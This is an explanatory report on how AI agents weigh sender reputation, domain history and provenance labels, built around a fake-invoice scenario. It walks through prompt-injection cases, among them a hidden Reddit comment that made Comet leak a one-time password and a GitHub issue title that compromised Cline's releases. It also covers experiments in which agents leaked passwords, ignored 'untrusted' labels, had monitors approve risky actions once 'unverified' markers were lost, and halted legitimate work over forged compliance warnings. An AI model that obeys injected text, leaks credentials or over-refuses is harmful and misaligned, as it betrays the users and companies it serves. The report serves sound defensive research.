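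If the letter with Northfield's new bank details were on Google Drive, the agent should trust it no more than the email that linked to it. The same applies to other shared services. Another group in Cloudflare's report, FrumpyToad, put encrypted commands for its malware in the descriptions of Google Calendar events. An agent that manages a calendar routinely reads event descriptions, including some in invitations from strangers.

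### Prompt injections on trusted platforms

A comment on a trusted site can make an agent act without any malware or fake page. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, demonstrated this in 2025 on Comet, the AI browser from Perplexity. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They put instructions in a Reddit comment, behind the tag that hides spoilers, and then asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet did the following without further input from the user:

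1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
2. It started a login with that address, so that Perplexity emailed a one-time password.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the password.
4. It posted the address and the password as a reply to the Reddit comment.

An attacker who read the reply could have taken over the account. The agent visited only Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail, and the stolen data left through Reddit, so a rule against unfamiliar domains would have blocked almost nothing. The login used "perplexity.ai." with a final dot, which browsers treat as a separate site, and an exact comparison would have caught the difference. Chaikin and Sahib say Perplexity's early fixes were incomplete.

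A real attack in February 2026 used a similar weakness. Cline, an AI coding tool, had an agent based on Anthropic's Claude that sorted the issues people filed on its GitHub page, such as bug reports. Any GitHub user could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and it had permission to run commands. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains the route that security researcher Adnan Khan had found. An attacker could write an issue title that made Claude install software from the attacker's copy of the project. That software could then tamper with stored files that Cline's nightly release program also used, and steal the keys for publishing new versions.

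Khan published the finding on February 9. Eight days later, somebody published an unauthorized version of Cline that also installed a separate AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to an injection in the title of issue 8904, though SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker got the key. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the version. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline described the OpenClaw package as non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had leaked.

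The attacker benefited from the reputations of both GitHub and Cline. The hostile title appeared on GitHub, on the page of the project the agent served. The unauthorized software then reached developers under Cline's real name, through its official channel.

A company's own website can also let in hostile text. Salesforce, which makes sales software, lets its customers put a form on their sites that adds each enquiry to their sales records. Researchers at the security firm Noma showed that instructions typed into this form could make Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, leak information about other potential customers.

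Salesforce had limited which outside domains its pages could load images from, which should have prevented the leak. But one approved domain, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired. Willison recounts that the researchers registered it and received the data there. Salesforce has since recovered the domain and, according to The Hacker News (2025), now lets its agents send output only to addresses on a trusted list. A list like this is safe only while someone checks that the right people still own every domain on it.

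There is no good count of how much hostile text is on reputable platforms. Google searched a public archive of the web for prompt injections but left social media for a later study. Most of what it found at first was harmless, such as research papers and security articles that quoted injections to explain them. An agent that treated these quotations as attacks would distrust the people who document the problem. Malicious injections in the archive rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, though Google found no sophisticated campaigns.

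### Old domains with new owners

When a domain expires and the registry deletes it, anyone can register it again. Infoblox (2026), which provides DNS services to companies, counted about 50,400 of these re-registrations a day under generic TLDs in the first half of the year, nearly a fifth of all new registrations there. Many of the buyers are investors, and some are security researchers trying to keep criminals from getting the names.

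Infoblox's *$7 Million in Expired Domains Fuel a Streaming Empire* (2026) describes a criminal group, Sable Squirrel, that buys domains for their history. It controls more than 10,000 and uses them mostly to stream football illegally and draw viewers to gambling sites. In late 2025 it also began using hundreds of them to control malware. Its purchases include healthymagination.com, once the home of a General Electric health programme, and rezilion.com, which belonged to a cybersecurity company. Infoblox confirmed payments of more than $430,000 for roughly 160 domains, and estimates from these that the group has spent over $7 million.

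An age check catches some of these domains. If the registry deleted a domain before the sale, its creation date resets. Sable Squirrel typically starts using a domain about five days after buying it, so the domain would still look new. But registrars auction some expired domains before deletion, and those usually keep their original creation date. Software that relies on the date a domain was first seen would misjudge both kinds of domain.

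The worst case for the invoice agent would be a supplier that closed down and let its domain lapse. A fraudster who bought northfieldpaper.example could publish new DNS records and pass DMARC for the domain on file. SIDN's *Used domain names are valuable* warns that the new owner might also receive mail meant for the old one and use it to reset passwords. The company could guard against this by storing each supplier domain's registration date and registrar, and asking a person to investigate if either changes. Honest companies also change registrars, so this would produce some false alarms.

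Scammers have already used password resets to take over publishers' accounts on the Snap Store, which distributes software for Linux computers. In *Malware Peddlers Are Now Hijacking Snap Publisher Domains*, popey (2026), who used to work for the store's owner, Canonical, explains that the scammers looked for publishers whose domains had expired, registered those domains, reset the account passwords and sent out fake cryptocurrency wallets as updates to existing programs. popey identified two hijacked domains and thinks there are more.

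An attacker can sometimes publish under a reputable domain name while its owner still holds it. In February 2025, a group took over subdomains of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention by exploiting misconfigured DNS records for cloud services. According to Infoblox threat researchers Portal and Burton, hundreds of the group's web addresses soon appeared in search results, where the agency's credibility improved their ranking. An agent that preferred official health sources could have opened one because of that preference.

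### The case against reputation

Reputation records past conduct, mostly towards people. Spam complaints and phishing reports come from readers who notice something wrong. Readers don't report text they can't see, so a site could carry hidden prompt injections for months without harming its reputation. Someone reading the Reddit thread would have had to click on the spoiler to find the instructions.

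Reputation also becomes more valuable to attackers as more agents rely on it. Suppose a fraudster sends 1,000 companies a fake invoice for $18,400, and a reputable domain raises the share that pay from 0.1% to 0.6% (both rates are invented). The domain brings in five more payments, worth $92,000. Sable Squirrel paid an average of about $2,700 for the domains whose prices Infoblox confirmed, so the fraudster would make a large profit. If the agents gave reputation no weight, the fraudster would gain nothing by buying it. popey describes something similar at the Snap Store, where scammers took over old accounts because new ones attracted scrutiny.

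A rule based on domain age excludes honest newcomers for a month, but an agent that prefers established names may disadvantage them for much longer, because it rarely gives them a chance to build a record. Many newcomers also rely on the reputation of a larger service. A bakery that opened three weeks ago can send its mail through Amazon SES and share its price list on Google Drive, and people will accept both. Amazon and Google can't simply stop letting customers use their reputations, because honest customers depend on them.

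Reputation is still useful despite these strong objections. At $2,700, a domain with a history costs about 5,500 times as much as the cheapest new ones, which sell for $0.49. A criminal who uses up thousands of domains can't afford to buy ones with a good history, so reputation still helps against cheap bulk attacks. It helps much less against a fraudster seeking one large payment, or one who steals an account and pays nothing for the domain.

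A bad reputation should also be more reliable evidence than a good one, because criminals have much more reason to acquire a good name than a bad one. An agent can therefore count a bad reputation against a message without letting a good one exempt the message from other checks.

### Accounts and conversations

An agent can recover some of the lost information by judging something smaller than a domain. On GitHub it could consider the account that wrote an issue, and on Google Drive the account that owns a file. For an email, it could check whether the company really took part in the conversation quoted below the message. Here is how such checks would have worked in the documented cases:

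| What the agent checks | A case it could catch | A case it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the author is a known contributor | The issue on Cline's GitHub page | A contributor's stolen account |
| How long the account has existed | A scammer's new Snap Store account | The old accounts that scammers took over |
| Whether the quoted emails exist in the company's mailboxes | The invented conversation sent through Amazon SES | Replies inside real conversations, as Darktrace found |

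These checks can conflict with the agent's purpose. If Cline's agent had ignored everyone except known contributors, the attack would probably have failed, but the agent existed to sort reports from strangers. Applying these checks to Reddit comments raises a similar problem, since useful answers often come from people with no track record.

The agent may also lack the data it needs to judge a commenter. A web tool that returns only a page's text can lose the boundaries between comments, so the agent can't tell which account wrote which sentence. Even if the tool keeps the username, the agent would have to collect that person's past posts to find out how they have behaved, which is a lot of surveillance of someone who merely left a comment.

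Checking whether a quoted conversation took place intrudes on employees' privacy. The invented thread in Securelist's case was supposedly between an employee and a supplier, so the agent's software would have had to search that employee's mailbox. Giving the language model access to the mailbox would be a mistake, because an attacker could then use prompt injection to steal other mail. Ordinary code could run the search instead and return only whether it found the quoted messages.

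Few organisations have enough data to track changes of domain ownership. *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) introduces EchoLoc, a system that compares new registrations with historical records and then examines the websites. Over 32 days it found 1.5 million re-registered domains. Infoblox's customers had looked up 66,000 of these since their re-registration, and the researchers classified more than 9,000 as malicious. In tests, 95% of the domains that EchoLoc flagged as malicious really were.

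EchoLoc constantly needs new registration data and records of which domains Infoblox's customers look up. The researchers used aggregated and anonymized records, but someone had to collect the original records first. Even with this data, the researchers had to assume that a re-registered domain had a new owner, because registries usually hide owners' names, partly to comply with privacy rules. Those rules protect honest people, but they also hide changes of ownership, which an agent most needs to detect.

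### Changes in a sender's behaviour

Darktrace tries to detect stolen mailboxes by learning how each sender normally behaves and looking for departures from it. The suppliers in its cases had never before linked to that file-sharing site. In the hijacked conversation, its software gave the genuine messages an anomaly score of 0 and the intruder's messages the maximum of 100, and held back the intruder's messages. Some other hacked senders had no history with the customer, so the clues were more general, such as a first email sent by blind copy to many people.

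A vendor chose to publish these successes and didn't give a false-positive rate. Suppose an unfamiliar file-sharing link is as good a sign as the one in the invented example, appearing in 60% of hostile emails and 3% of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 20. If stolen mailboxes send only a tiny share of suppliers' emails, most emails with such a link will still be honest.

An unfamiliar link is a more useful sign in requests to change a bank account. In the earlier example, such a request had a 7% chance of being fraudulent if it passed DMARC from a domain on file. An unfamiliar link would raise that chance to about 60%, and finding none would lower it to 3%. On an $18,400 invoice, a 3% chance of fraud is still an expected loss of about $550, which is more than it costs to phone Northfield.

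The agent can learn little from the request itself, because a change of bank account is unusual for any supplier. Northfield has received payments into the same account for six years, so an honest change would look as unusual as a fraudulent one. If the software treated account changes as less suspicious after seeing enough honest ones, it would also treat fraudulent changes as less suspicious.

Software that learns normal behaviour needs a record of who writes to whom, when, and with what kinds of links and attachments. It has less to learn from when a company deletes old mail to protect privacy, and a new supplier has no history. An attacker who takes over a mailbox can read the same history, including six years of Northfield's invoices, and then write a fake invoice that matches them.

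## Do language models weigh provenance sensibly when they are shown it?

Ordinary code can compare a verified domain with the supplier file, but many developers leave the judgment to the language model. They put the sender's address, a DMARC result or a word such as "untrusted" next to the content and expect the model to take it into account. In experiments, models respond to such information unevenly, and an unsupported claim of authority can outweigh a warning beside it. Most of these experiments used small or superseded models, so the strongest current models may do better.

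### A colleague's name and a stranger's address

*Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes four phishing tests on an email agent. Varonis built the agent on the OpenClaw platform, connected it to a Gmail inbox of realistic but fake business records, and tried two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It ran each test with two sets of standing instructions. The strict set told the agent to verify people's identities before acting on sensitive requests.

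| What the email asked for | The main warning sign | Generic instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dan", the team lead, needs access to a test system during an outage | An outside Gmail address | Sent passwords and access keys | The same |
| Someone working from home needs this week's customer list | A request to send it outside the company | Sent the records of 247 customers | The same |
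| The reader should claim a $100 gift card | A suspicious link | Opened the page and entered made-up details, then stopped | Blocked it |
| The reader should connect a timesheet app to their Google account | The address Google would send the user to next | Stopped before granting access | The same |

The agent examined web addresses carefully. In the timesheet test, it extracted the redirect address from a genuine Google sign-in link, visited the site and recognised it as suspicious, though visiting was itself a risk. But it ignored a much simpler clue in Dan's email, where the display name was a colleague's but the gmail.com address was not. Such an email would normally pass DMARC for gmail.com, but code that compared the sender's domain with the company's would have caught it.

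The strict instructions covered this case, and the agent acknowledged afterwards that it had broken them. Varonis thinks the agent put the apparent emergency ahead of the identity check. Longer email safety instructions helped in the lower-stakes tests but didn't fully prevent the leak of passwords. Four scenarios are a small sample, and Varonis sells protection against such failures, but an email from "Northfield Paper" at a webmail address would exploit the same weakness.

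### Judging a website by its name

Models know a good deal about which sources are prominent. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 10,000 web domains. It used PageRank to measure prominence. PageRank, developed at Google, gives a site a high score if many important sites link to it. In the main test, each model scored a list of ten domains, one from each PageRank level. The table gives the correlation between each model's order and the PageRank order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

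| Model | Domain names only | With text from each site |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The text made every model's ranking worse. Yao and colleagues suggest that several long passages draw a model's attention to surface features instead of the source. This is worrying for agents, because the owner of a hostile site writes its text.

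But the text didn't always mislead the models. When they scored one site at a time, it made little difference to most of them. When they compared two sites with nearly the same PageRank, it helped a lot. Qwen3-32B picked the higher-ranked site 37% of the time from the names alone and 73% of the time with the text. (Since 37% is worse than guessing, the way the benchmark scored these close pairs may explain part of the gap.)

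PageRank is also a poor measure of trustworthiness. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a respected specialist blog can score below a news aggregator, and that some official sites score low because few other sites link to them. Northfield's site and its lookalike would surely both score near the bottom, while sites.google.com would benefit from Google's prominence, so even a model that reproduced PageRank perfectly would not help with the invoice.

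Provenance might be more useful to an agent doing research. Yao and colleagues collected 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten web pages of mixed PageRank. With all ten pages, the models answered 51–58% of the questions correctly, barely better than chance. When a model first scored the sources by web address alone and kept only the top one, accuracy rose to 63–77%. Keeping only the most relevant page instead gave 38–63%. The questions came from subjects with a lot of online misinformation, where prominent sources have an unusually large advantage.

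### Repetition can beat a better source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested what models do when two sources disagree. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that differed in one fact about a fictional person, place or product. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far each model's answer shifted. Across 7,440 pairs of tables, 11 of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both private individuals and social media users.

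Repeating the weaker source's claim could reverse this preference, and fraudsters can do that for free. If the email, the PDF and the linked letter all give the same new account number for Northfield, a model may treat them as three pieces of evidence, although one person could have written all three. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%, but also weakened some of the models' original preferences.

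Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was significantly opposed to the one it had acted on. A developer therefore can't reliably predict how an agent will behave by asking it which sources are credible.

### A credibility score from citations

Software can also calculate credibility and give the model the result. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *AuthRank*, did this for collections of reports on cyberattacks, where attackers might plant false documents. Their system works in four steps:

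1. A language model compares documents on similar subjects and rates, from 0 to 1, how far the later one continues the discussion in the earlier one. Each rating becomes the weight of a link from the later document to the earlier one.
2. The software calculates PageRank over these links, so that support from a well-supported document counts for more. With n documents, the score of document d is:

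```
score(d) = 0.15/n + 0.85 × the sum, over every document j that links to d, of
           score(j) × (weight of j's link to d) / (total weight of j's links)
```

3. It reduces the scores of old documents, adds a term for the average score of the authors' earlier work, and rescales everything to run from 0 to 1.
4. For each question, it finds twice as many relevant passages as it needs and keeps the half with the highest scores. The model receives these passages with their scores and an instruction to prefer high ones.

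The scores improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases on a standard set of questions, with one to five false documents planted for each. In a separate demonstration, an attacker published a blog post claiming that a domain they planned to use for malware was harmless. The model repeated this claim without the scores, but answered that it didn't know when it was given them.

The system has the same weakness as reputation. In a collection of 300 documents, one that nothing links to gets 0.15/300 = 0.0005 in the second step, whether it is a fraud or the first honest report of a new attack. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that new authors score low and that they didn't measure how many honest reports would score too low as a result. They also assumed that attackers wouldn't target the score itself, for instance by impersonating a respected author or publishing documents that support each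 other. They call their tests on cyberattack reports illustrative because the tests used about 300 excerpts and a handful of cases. Some planted documents also gained links from honest ones because much of the planted content was true.

### The same statement under two labels

Those experiments concern credibility, while *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines authority. The researchers wrote or adapted 450 tasks in which a model had to choose an agent's next tool and fill in the details. Each prompt included the user's request, trusted records and a rule about which sources could determine the action. They then added one statement and changed only the label in front of it.

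In one task, the right action was to exchange a customer's item. A supporting statement said the customer had requested an exchange, and a competing one called for cancelling the order. Each statement appeared once labeled "trusted current" and once labeled "untrusted external". Across five open-weight models and 6,750 pairs of prompts for each kind of statement, switching the label changed the model's choice in 5.4% of pairs with competing statements and 1.7% of pairs with supporting ones.

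A difference in this direction is what one would expect. If a statement agrees with all the other evidence, the model will make the same choice whether or not it believes the statement. The label can change the outcome only if the statement favours something else. The error rates are a better measure of whether the models used the labels well:

| Added statement | Errors |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
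| Supporting, "trusted" | 5.7% |
| Supporting, "untrusted" | 6.0% |
| Competing, "trusted" | 12.2% |
| Competing, "untrusted" | 9.5% |

A competing statement raised the error rate by 5.5 percentage points when it was labeled "trusted" and by 2.8 when it was labeled "untrusted". The "untrusted" label removed only about half of the increase, even though such sources had no authority under the prompt's rule.

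Liao and colleagues also repeated the test without the rule. Adding the rule reduced errors caused by untrusted competing statements from 14.9% to 9.5%, but the benefit varied greatly by model. Mistral's error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite's stayed at about 28%. The rule also reduced errors when the competing statement was labelled "trusted", and switching the label changed the models' choices about as often with the rule as without it. The rule seems to have worked mainly by making the models follow the user's goal more closely, and less by making them pay attention to sources.

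Untrusted text can also influence a model only when better evidence is missing. In a baggage task, the user had authorized two bags, but an out-of-date note said four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the user's authorization, it chose four, and when they removed the note as well, it went back to two. This pattern occurred in 2.4% of such comparisons. An invoice agent could fail the same way if its lookup in the supplier file timed out and the only account number left was the one in the email. If the lookup fails, the software should stop the payment rather than let the model use the emailed number.

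Liao and colleagues filled their tasks with conflicting evidence on purpose, so these rates don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

### Losing the word "unverified"

In many systems, one model reads an email and another decides what to do. A model proposes an action, others summarise and store the information, and a monitor approves or refuses the action. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured what happens if a warning is lost as information passes between the models.

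Hu tested 11 models as monitors on 40 risky actions, such as approving a $9,800 invoice that has no matching purchase order. A note accompanied each action. In one version it attributed the claim "this action is authorized" to another agent and marked it "UNVERIFIED". In another, only the claim remained. Here are the approval rates for five of the monitors:

| Monitor | No claim | Claim with "unverified" | Claim alone | Claim with "verified" |
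|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

The first four monitors were more cautious when the marker was present, but treated a claim with no marker much like a verified one. Qwen2.5-3B responded to the claim but not the marker. Six of the 11 monitors approved most of the risky actions even with the marker.

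Ordinary processing often removes the marker that a claim is unverified, even without an attacker. In Hu's tests, models that wrote summaries lost the marker in 10–13% of cases, and models that compressed notes for storage lost it in 36–90%. When Hu linked a summariser, a memory and a monitor together, approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%, depending on the monitor. A better summariser kept the marker's wording 98% of the time, but approval was still 43–48%. Its summaries tended to state the authorization as fact and move the caveat to the end.

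Naming the source of a claim was also a weak substitute for the marker. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions when the claim was labeled "requester-reported", compared with 16% when it was labeled "UNVERIFIED" in the same test. A summary of Northfield's email that read "Northfield reports that it has changed banks" might therefore not make the next model cautious.

Hu tried instructing the monitors to accept only verified authorization. This worked for two of the Qwen models, but it made a smaller one more vulnerable and caused Llama-3.1-8B to refuse many safe requests. The marker itself also made Qwen2.5-14B refuse all 16 safe requests in the linked test. Hu therefore recommends attaching the status to the claim as structured data that the monitor reads directly. An invoice agent could store the verified domain and "not confirmed by phone" in separate fields that no model is allowed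 to rewrite.

### Labels that a stranger can write

A label placed in the model's input is itself text, so an attacker can write one too. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how models distinguish a user's words from a web page or from their own reasoning. Developers mark each of these sources with its own tags. The researchers put identical passages inside different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. They then applied the classifier to text whose style didn't match its tag.

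Style usually outweighed the label. In one test, Ye and colleagues tagged an entire conversation as the user's words, but for passages written like the model's own reasoning, the classifier still gave an average probability of 85% that they were its reasoning. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier measured the least confusion and 70% where it measured the most. A model may therefore give some of a finance manager's authority to an email that sounds like the manager's instruction, whatever its label. Ye and colleagues found that plainly stating who is speaking can have a similar effect.

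In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) tested labels and forged claims of origin together in 1,200 runs with three agent programs and five models. The agents received harmful requests from another agent. In one program, the models complied with 74% of the requests when there was no label and 13% when there was a prominent "untrusted" label. When the attacker added a line claiming that the message came directly from the user, the figure rose to 52%. In another program, the same forgery made no significant difference. Labels help, but a developer can't assume that they will still protect a particular agent when an attacker forges a message's origin.

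The agents' memories affected their decisions more than the labels did. In a smaller test with one model, agents went along with 40% of the requests when they had no relevant memory, 81% when they remembered a similar task succeeding, and 6% when they remembered one failing. If an invoice agent stores "bank details changed, payment successful" after a fraud that nobody has noticed, it may be easier to defraud again.

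A label that only the software can write differs from one that a sender can type into a message. *ROPE* (2026), for example, enforces labels outside the model, on the assumption that an attacker can type a trusted sender's name but can't send from that sender's address.

### False warnings

Forged text can also stop an agent from doing legitimate work. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, took 51 tasks that an agent ought to complete and added a fake "urgent compliance hold" to content the agent would read. The table shows how often the fake hold stopped an agent from completing a task it could otherwise do.

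| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Telling an agent to be careful made the attack work better. The effect was largest for Gemini, which had resisted the attack best under ordinary instructions. Gemini still completed 96% of the tasks when there was no fake warning.

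Xiao then labelled each source with its level of trust and told the agents to check a warning against an official record, or against the content itself, before stopping. On 15 document tasks, this raised DeepSeek's completion rate from 27% under the cautious instructions to 100%, GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73% and Gemini's from 13% to 100%. Xiao supplied correct labels, so the test measured how well the models used them and didn't cover how a company would produce them.

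Forging the labels had little effect on these tasks. The three models stopped work in 0%, 20% and 7% of cases with forged labels, compared with 0%, 27% and 0% with correct ones. In the transcripts that Xiao inspected, the agents had checked the warning against the official record, which the forger couldn't change. When Xiao changed the record too, the agents stopped in at least 93% of cases, which was correct given its contents. The method worked less well on 16 publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4 completed only 38% and forged labels made Gemini stop more often.

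A fraudster could put a false warning in the Northfield email, such as a notice that the old account is frozen because of fraud. Xiao's results suggest that the agent will handle the warning better if it can check the supplier file, but the file can't show whether the bank has frozen the account.

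## How do mail services, browsers and agent platforms use these signals now?

A company that connects an agent to its email usually gets many of these checks from a mail service, a browser or a scanning product, whose makers have already decided what happens when a check fails. Some products block or label suspect content before the agent reads it. Others are designed on the assumption that the agent will read hostile text, so they limit what it can do afterwards.

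### Mailboxes built for agents

AgentMail provides mailboxes for agents. Amazon's mail servers run SPF, DKIM and DMARC on each incoming email. According to AgentMail's *Why are my emails not showing up?*, AgentMail then drops an email that fails DMARC if the domain's policy is "quarantine" or "reject". If the policy is "none", it delivers such an email with the label "unauthenticated". It also applies that label if none of the three checks passes and the email isn't dropped. All other emails arrive without the label.

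Emails with northfieldpaper.example on the "From" line would fare as follows:

| Email | Northfield's DMARC policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, sent directly | any | Delivered |
| Genuine, forwarded with its signature intact | any | Delivered |
| Genuine, edited by a mailing list | reject | Dropped, with a few exceptions |
| Forged, SPF pass for quickpost.example | reject | Dropped |
| Forged, SPF pass for quickpost.example | none | Delivered, labelled |
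| Forged, SPF pass for quickpost.example | no record | Delivered without the label |

The last row is dangerous because AgentMail leaves off the label if any one check passes, even for an unrelated domain. A missing label therefore doesn't show that Northfield authorized the email. Since September 9, 2026, AgentMail has also supplied a separate field that lists each check's result with the domain it concerns and omits SPF passes for unrelated domains. The agent's software should read that field and check the domain against the supplier file.

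AgentMail used to drop any email that failed SPF or DKIM. Under that rule, it would have dropped an invoice that Northfield sent to the company's old address, because forwarding breaks SPF. The current rule avoids this mistake but is still stricter than the DMARC standard, because AgentMail drops failing mail based solely on the domain's policy, even if that policy is only "quarantine".

The exceptions in the third row use ARC headers, in which a forwarder records that the original email was authentic. AgentMail accepts this record if the forwarder is google.com, microsoft.com, outlook.com or icloud.com. If those four stop adding ARC headers, AgentMail will start dropping some legitimate mail that it now delivers.

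AgentMail's server accepts an email before checking it. If the server then drops the email, Northfield's server still records a successful delivery, and the agent's company receives neither the email nor a notice. Northfield could wait weeks for payment of an invoice that the agent never saw. Under AgentMail's *Spam & Virus Detection*, the service keeps suspected spam but hides it from the agent unless a developer asks for it.

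AgentMail also lets a company accept mail only from addresses and domains on its own list. That would suit an invoice agent with a stable set of suppliers, though new suppliers couldn't reach it. The company should still check the authentication results, because a forged address at a domain with no DMARC record could match the list.

Other services leave more of the decision to the customer. According to *Authentication results now included in inbound route URL posts*, Mailgun passes the SPF, DKIM and DMARC results to the customer's software, which can filter, flag or redirect the message. Nylas' *Policies, Rules, and Lists* describes rules that block or file mail by the sender's address, domain or top-level domain.

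### Scanning the text for instructions

Sender checks don't stop a hidden instruction sent from a supplier's hacked mailbox, so Microsoft Defender also examines the text. O365Reports' *Detect and Block AI Prompt Injection Attacks in Emails with Microsoft Defender* (2026) explains that Defender reads the subject, the body, the quoted messages and any text hidden from the human reader, and decodes disguised passages before a language model classifies the text. Defender then combines this classification with its existing security signals. For phishing in general, these include signs of impersonation and first contact from a sender (Microsoft, 2026).

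If Defender finds an injection, it quarantines the email before delivery, so an assistant that reads the mailbox never receives it. In a notice to administrators, *MC1422060* (2026), Microsoft scheduled general release for October. The protection is on by default but requires one of the more expensive subscriptions. Office 365 IT Pros points out that Copilot can also read shared mailboxes, and suggests that shared mailboxes receiving outside mail need the subscription too. A company's accounts mailbox is often shared and receives outside mail.

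An administrator can release a legitimate email from quarantine, but Defender deletes quarantined emails after 15 days by default. Someone therefore has to review the quarantine regularly, or legitimate emails will eventually be lost, just as if they had been silently dropped.

AgentMail is testing its own detector, Agent Armor. In Hold mode, AgentMail withholds each message until the scan finishes, and keeps suspicious ones from the agent until someone releases them. Mails.ai instead gives each email a score from 0 to 1, delivers it regardless of the score, and leaves the customer's code to decide what to do, according to its *Prompt-injection scanning on every inbound*. The company warns customers never to treat a low score as "a green light".

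### Hiding all outside mail

Microsoft also offers a much blunter control that lets an administrator stop Copilot from using any email from outside the organisation, regardless of its text. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) explains that the software compares the sender's domain with the list of domains the organisation has registered with Microsoft. If the domain isn't on the list, the email stays in the inbox but Copilot can't find, summarise or quote it. The control is in preview, with general release due in late January 2027.

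It applies to old mail too, so users may suddenly get different answers to the same question. It also counts closely linked companies as outsiders, even if they have set up Microsoft's feature for sharing trust between organisations. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying it only to likely targets, such as executives, because companies get so much useful information from partners.

The invoice agent couldn't work under this control, because every supplier's email comes from outside. The control could also miss email that criminals forge in the company's own name if the software relies on the visible domain without requiring a DMARC pass. In the gateway attacks, Microsoft's "internal" header wrongly marked such email as internal.

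### Scoring a web page

Superagent sells a scanner that developers can call before an agent opens a web page. Superagent's *Web pages* describes three stages:

1. The scanner checks the domain's age, certificate, registrar and hosting network, and can look it up on blocklists.
2. It examines the page's code for redirects, hidden text, deceptive links and known patterns of prompt injection.
3. If the result is still uncertain, it opens the page in a browser and has a language model review the visible and hidden text.

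Superagent returns a score from 0 to 100, a confidence level and one of four verdicts: safe, caution, suspicious or dangerous. A site on a blocklist gets 0 immediately. The developer has to decide what the agent does with each verdict, because the scanner doesn't block anything itself.

When Superagent scans a new page, it first returns a preliminary score based only on the domain checks, then finishes the other checks in the background. Developers can have it wait for the full result, and usually should, because the preliminary score doesn't reflect what is on the page. If a fraudster put hidden instructions on sites.google.com, that score would reflect the age and clean record of Google's domain. Superagent also reuses stored results across customers, so a page may have changed since it was scanned.

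Superagent's *Email* describes a similar scan for messages. It checks the sender's domain, any mismatch between the "From" and "Reply-To" addresses, the text, the attachments and up to eight links. The scanner reads the SPF, DKIM and DMARC results from the Authentication-Results header, so a developer should first remove any such header that the company's own mail provider didn't add.

### What goes wrong without isolation

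Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading a user's data on another. An origin is the first part of a web address, such as https://northfieldpaper.example. An agent inside the browser can get around this policy because it reads text from many origins into one sequence and can open sites where the user is already signed in.

In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* reported attacks by the security firm on several AI browsers. In one, the user asked the agent to summarise a text file on GitHub. The file told the agent that "summarise" now meant carrying out the instructions in the file. The agent then did the following:

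1. It opened another site where the user was signed in and read the user's name.
2. It put the name into a web address, such as john.wikipedia.org.
3. It tried to open that address.

The address doesn't exist, but the computer has to look it up in the DNS, and anyone who can watch unencrypted DNS traffic can read the name. A list of approved domains that included wikipedia.org and its subdomains wouldn't have helped. As in the attack on Comet, the agent contacted only reputable sites.

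In another test, a malicious page made the agent sign the user into the attacker's account on a different service. The user might then have entered private information, thinking the account was their own. Trail of Bits didn't name the browsers because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure, so outsiders can't tell whether the current versions have the same flaws.

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. An agent that has read no outside content could contact any site. After reading from one origin, it could contact only that origin, and after reading from two, it could contact none. This would stop the theft through wikipedia.org, but it is very restrictive. Each file counts as a separate origin, so an agent that had opened Northfield's PDF and the linked letter couldn't then contact the company's bank.

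The proposal also would not stop attacks within a single site. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram message with hidden instructions to a test user, whose agent then leaked contact names and parts of other messages. If the agent can write messages on Instagram, it can send the data back to the attacker without leaving the site.

### Chrome's limits on sites and actions

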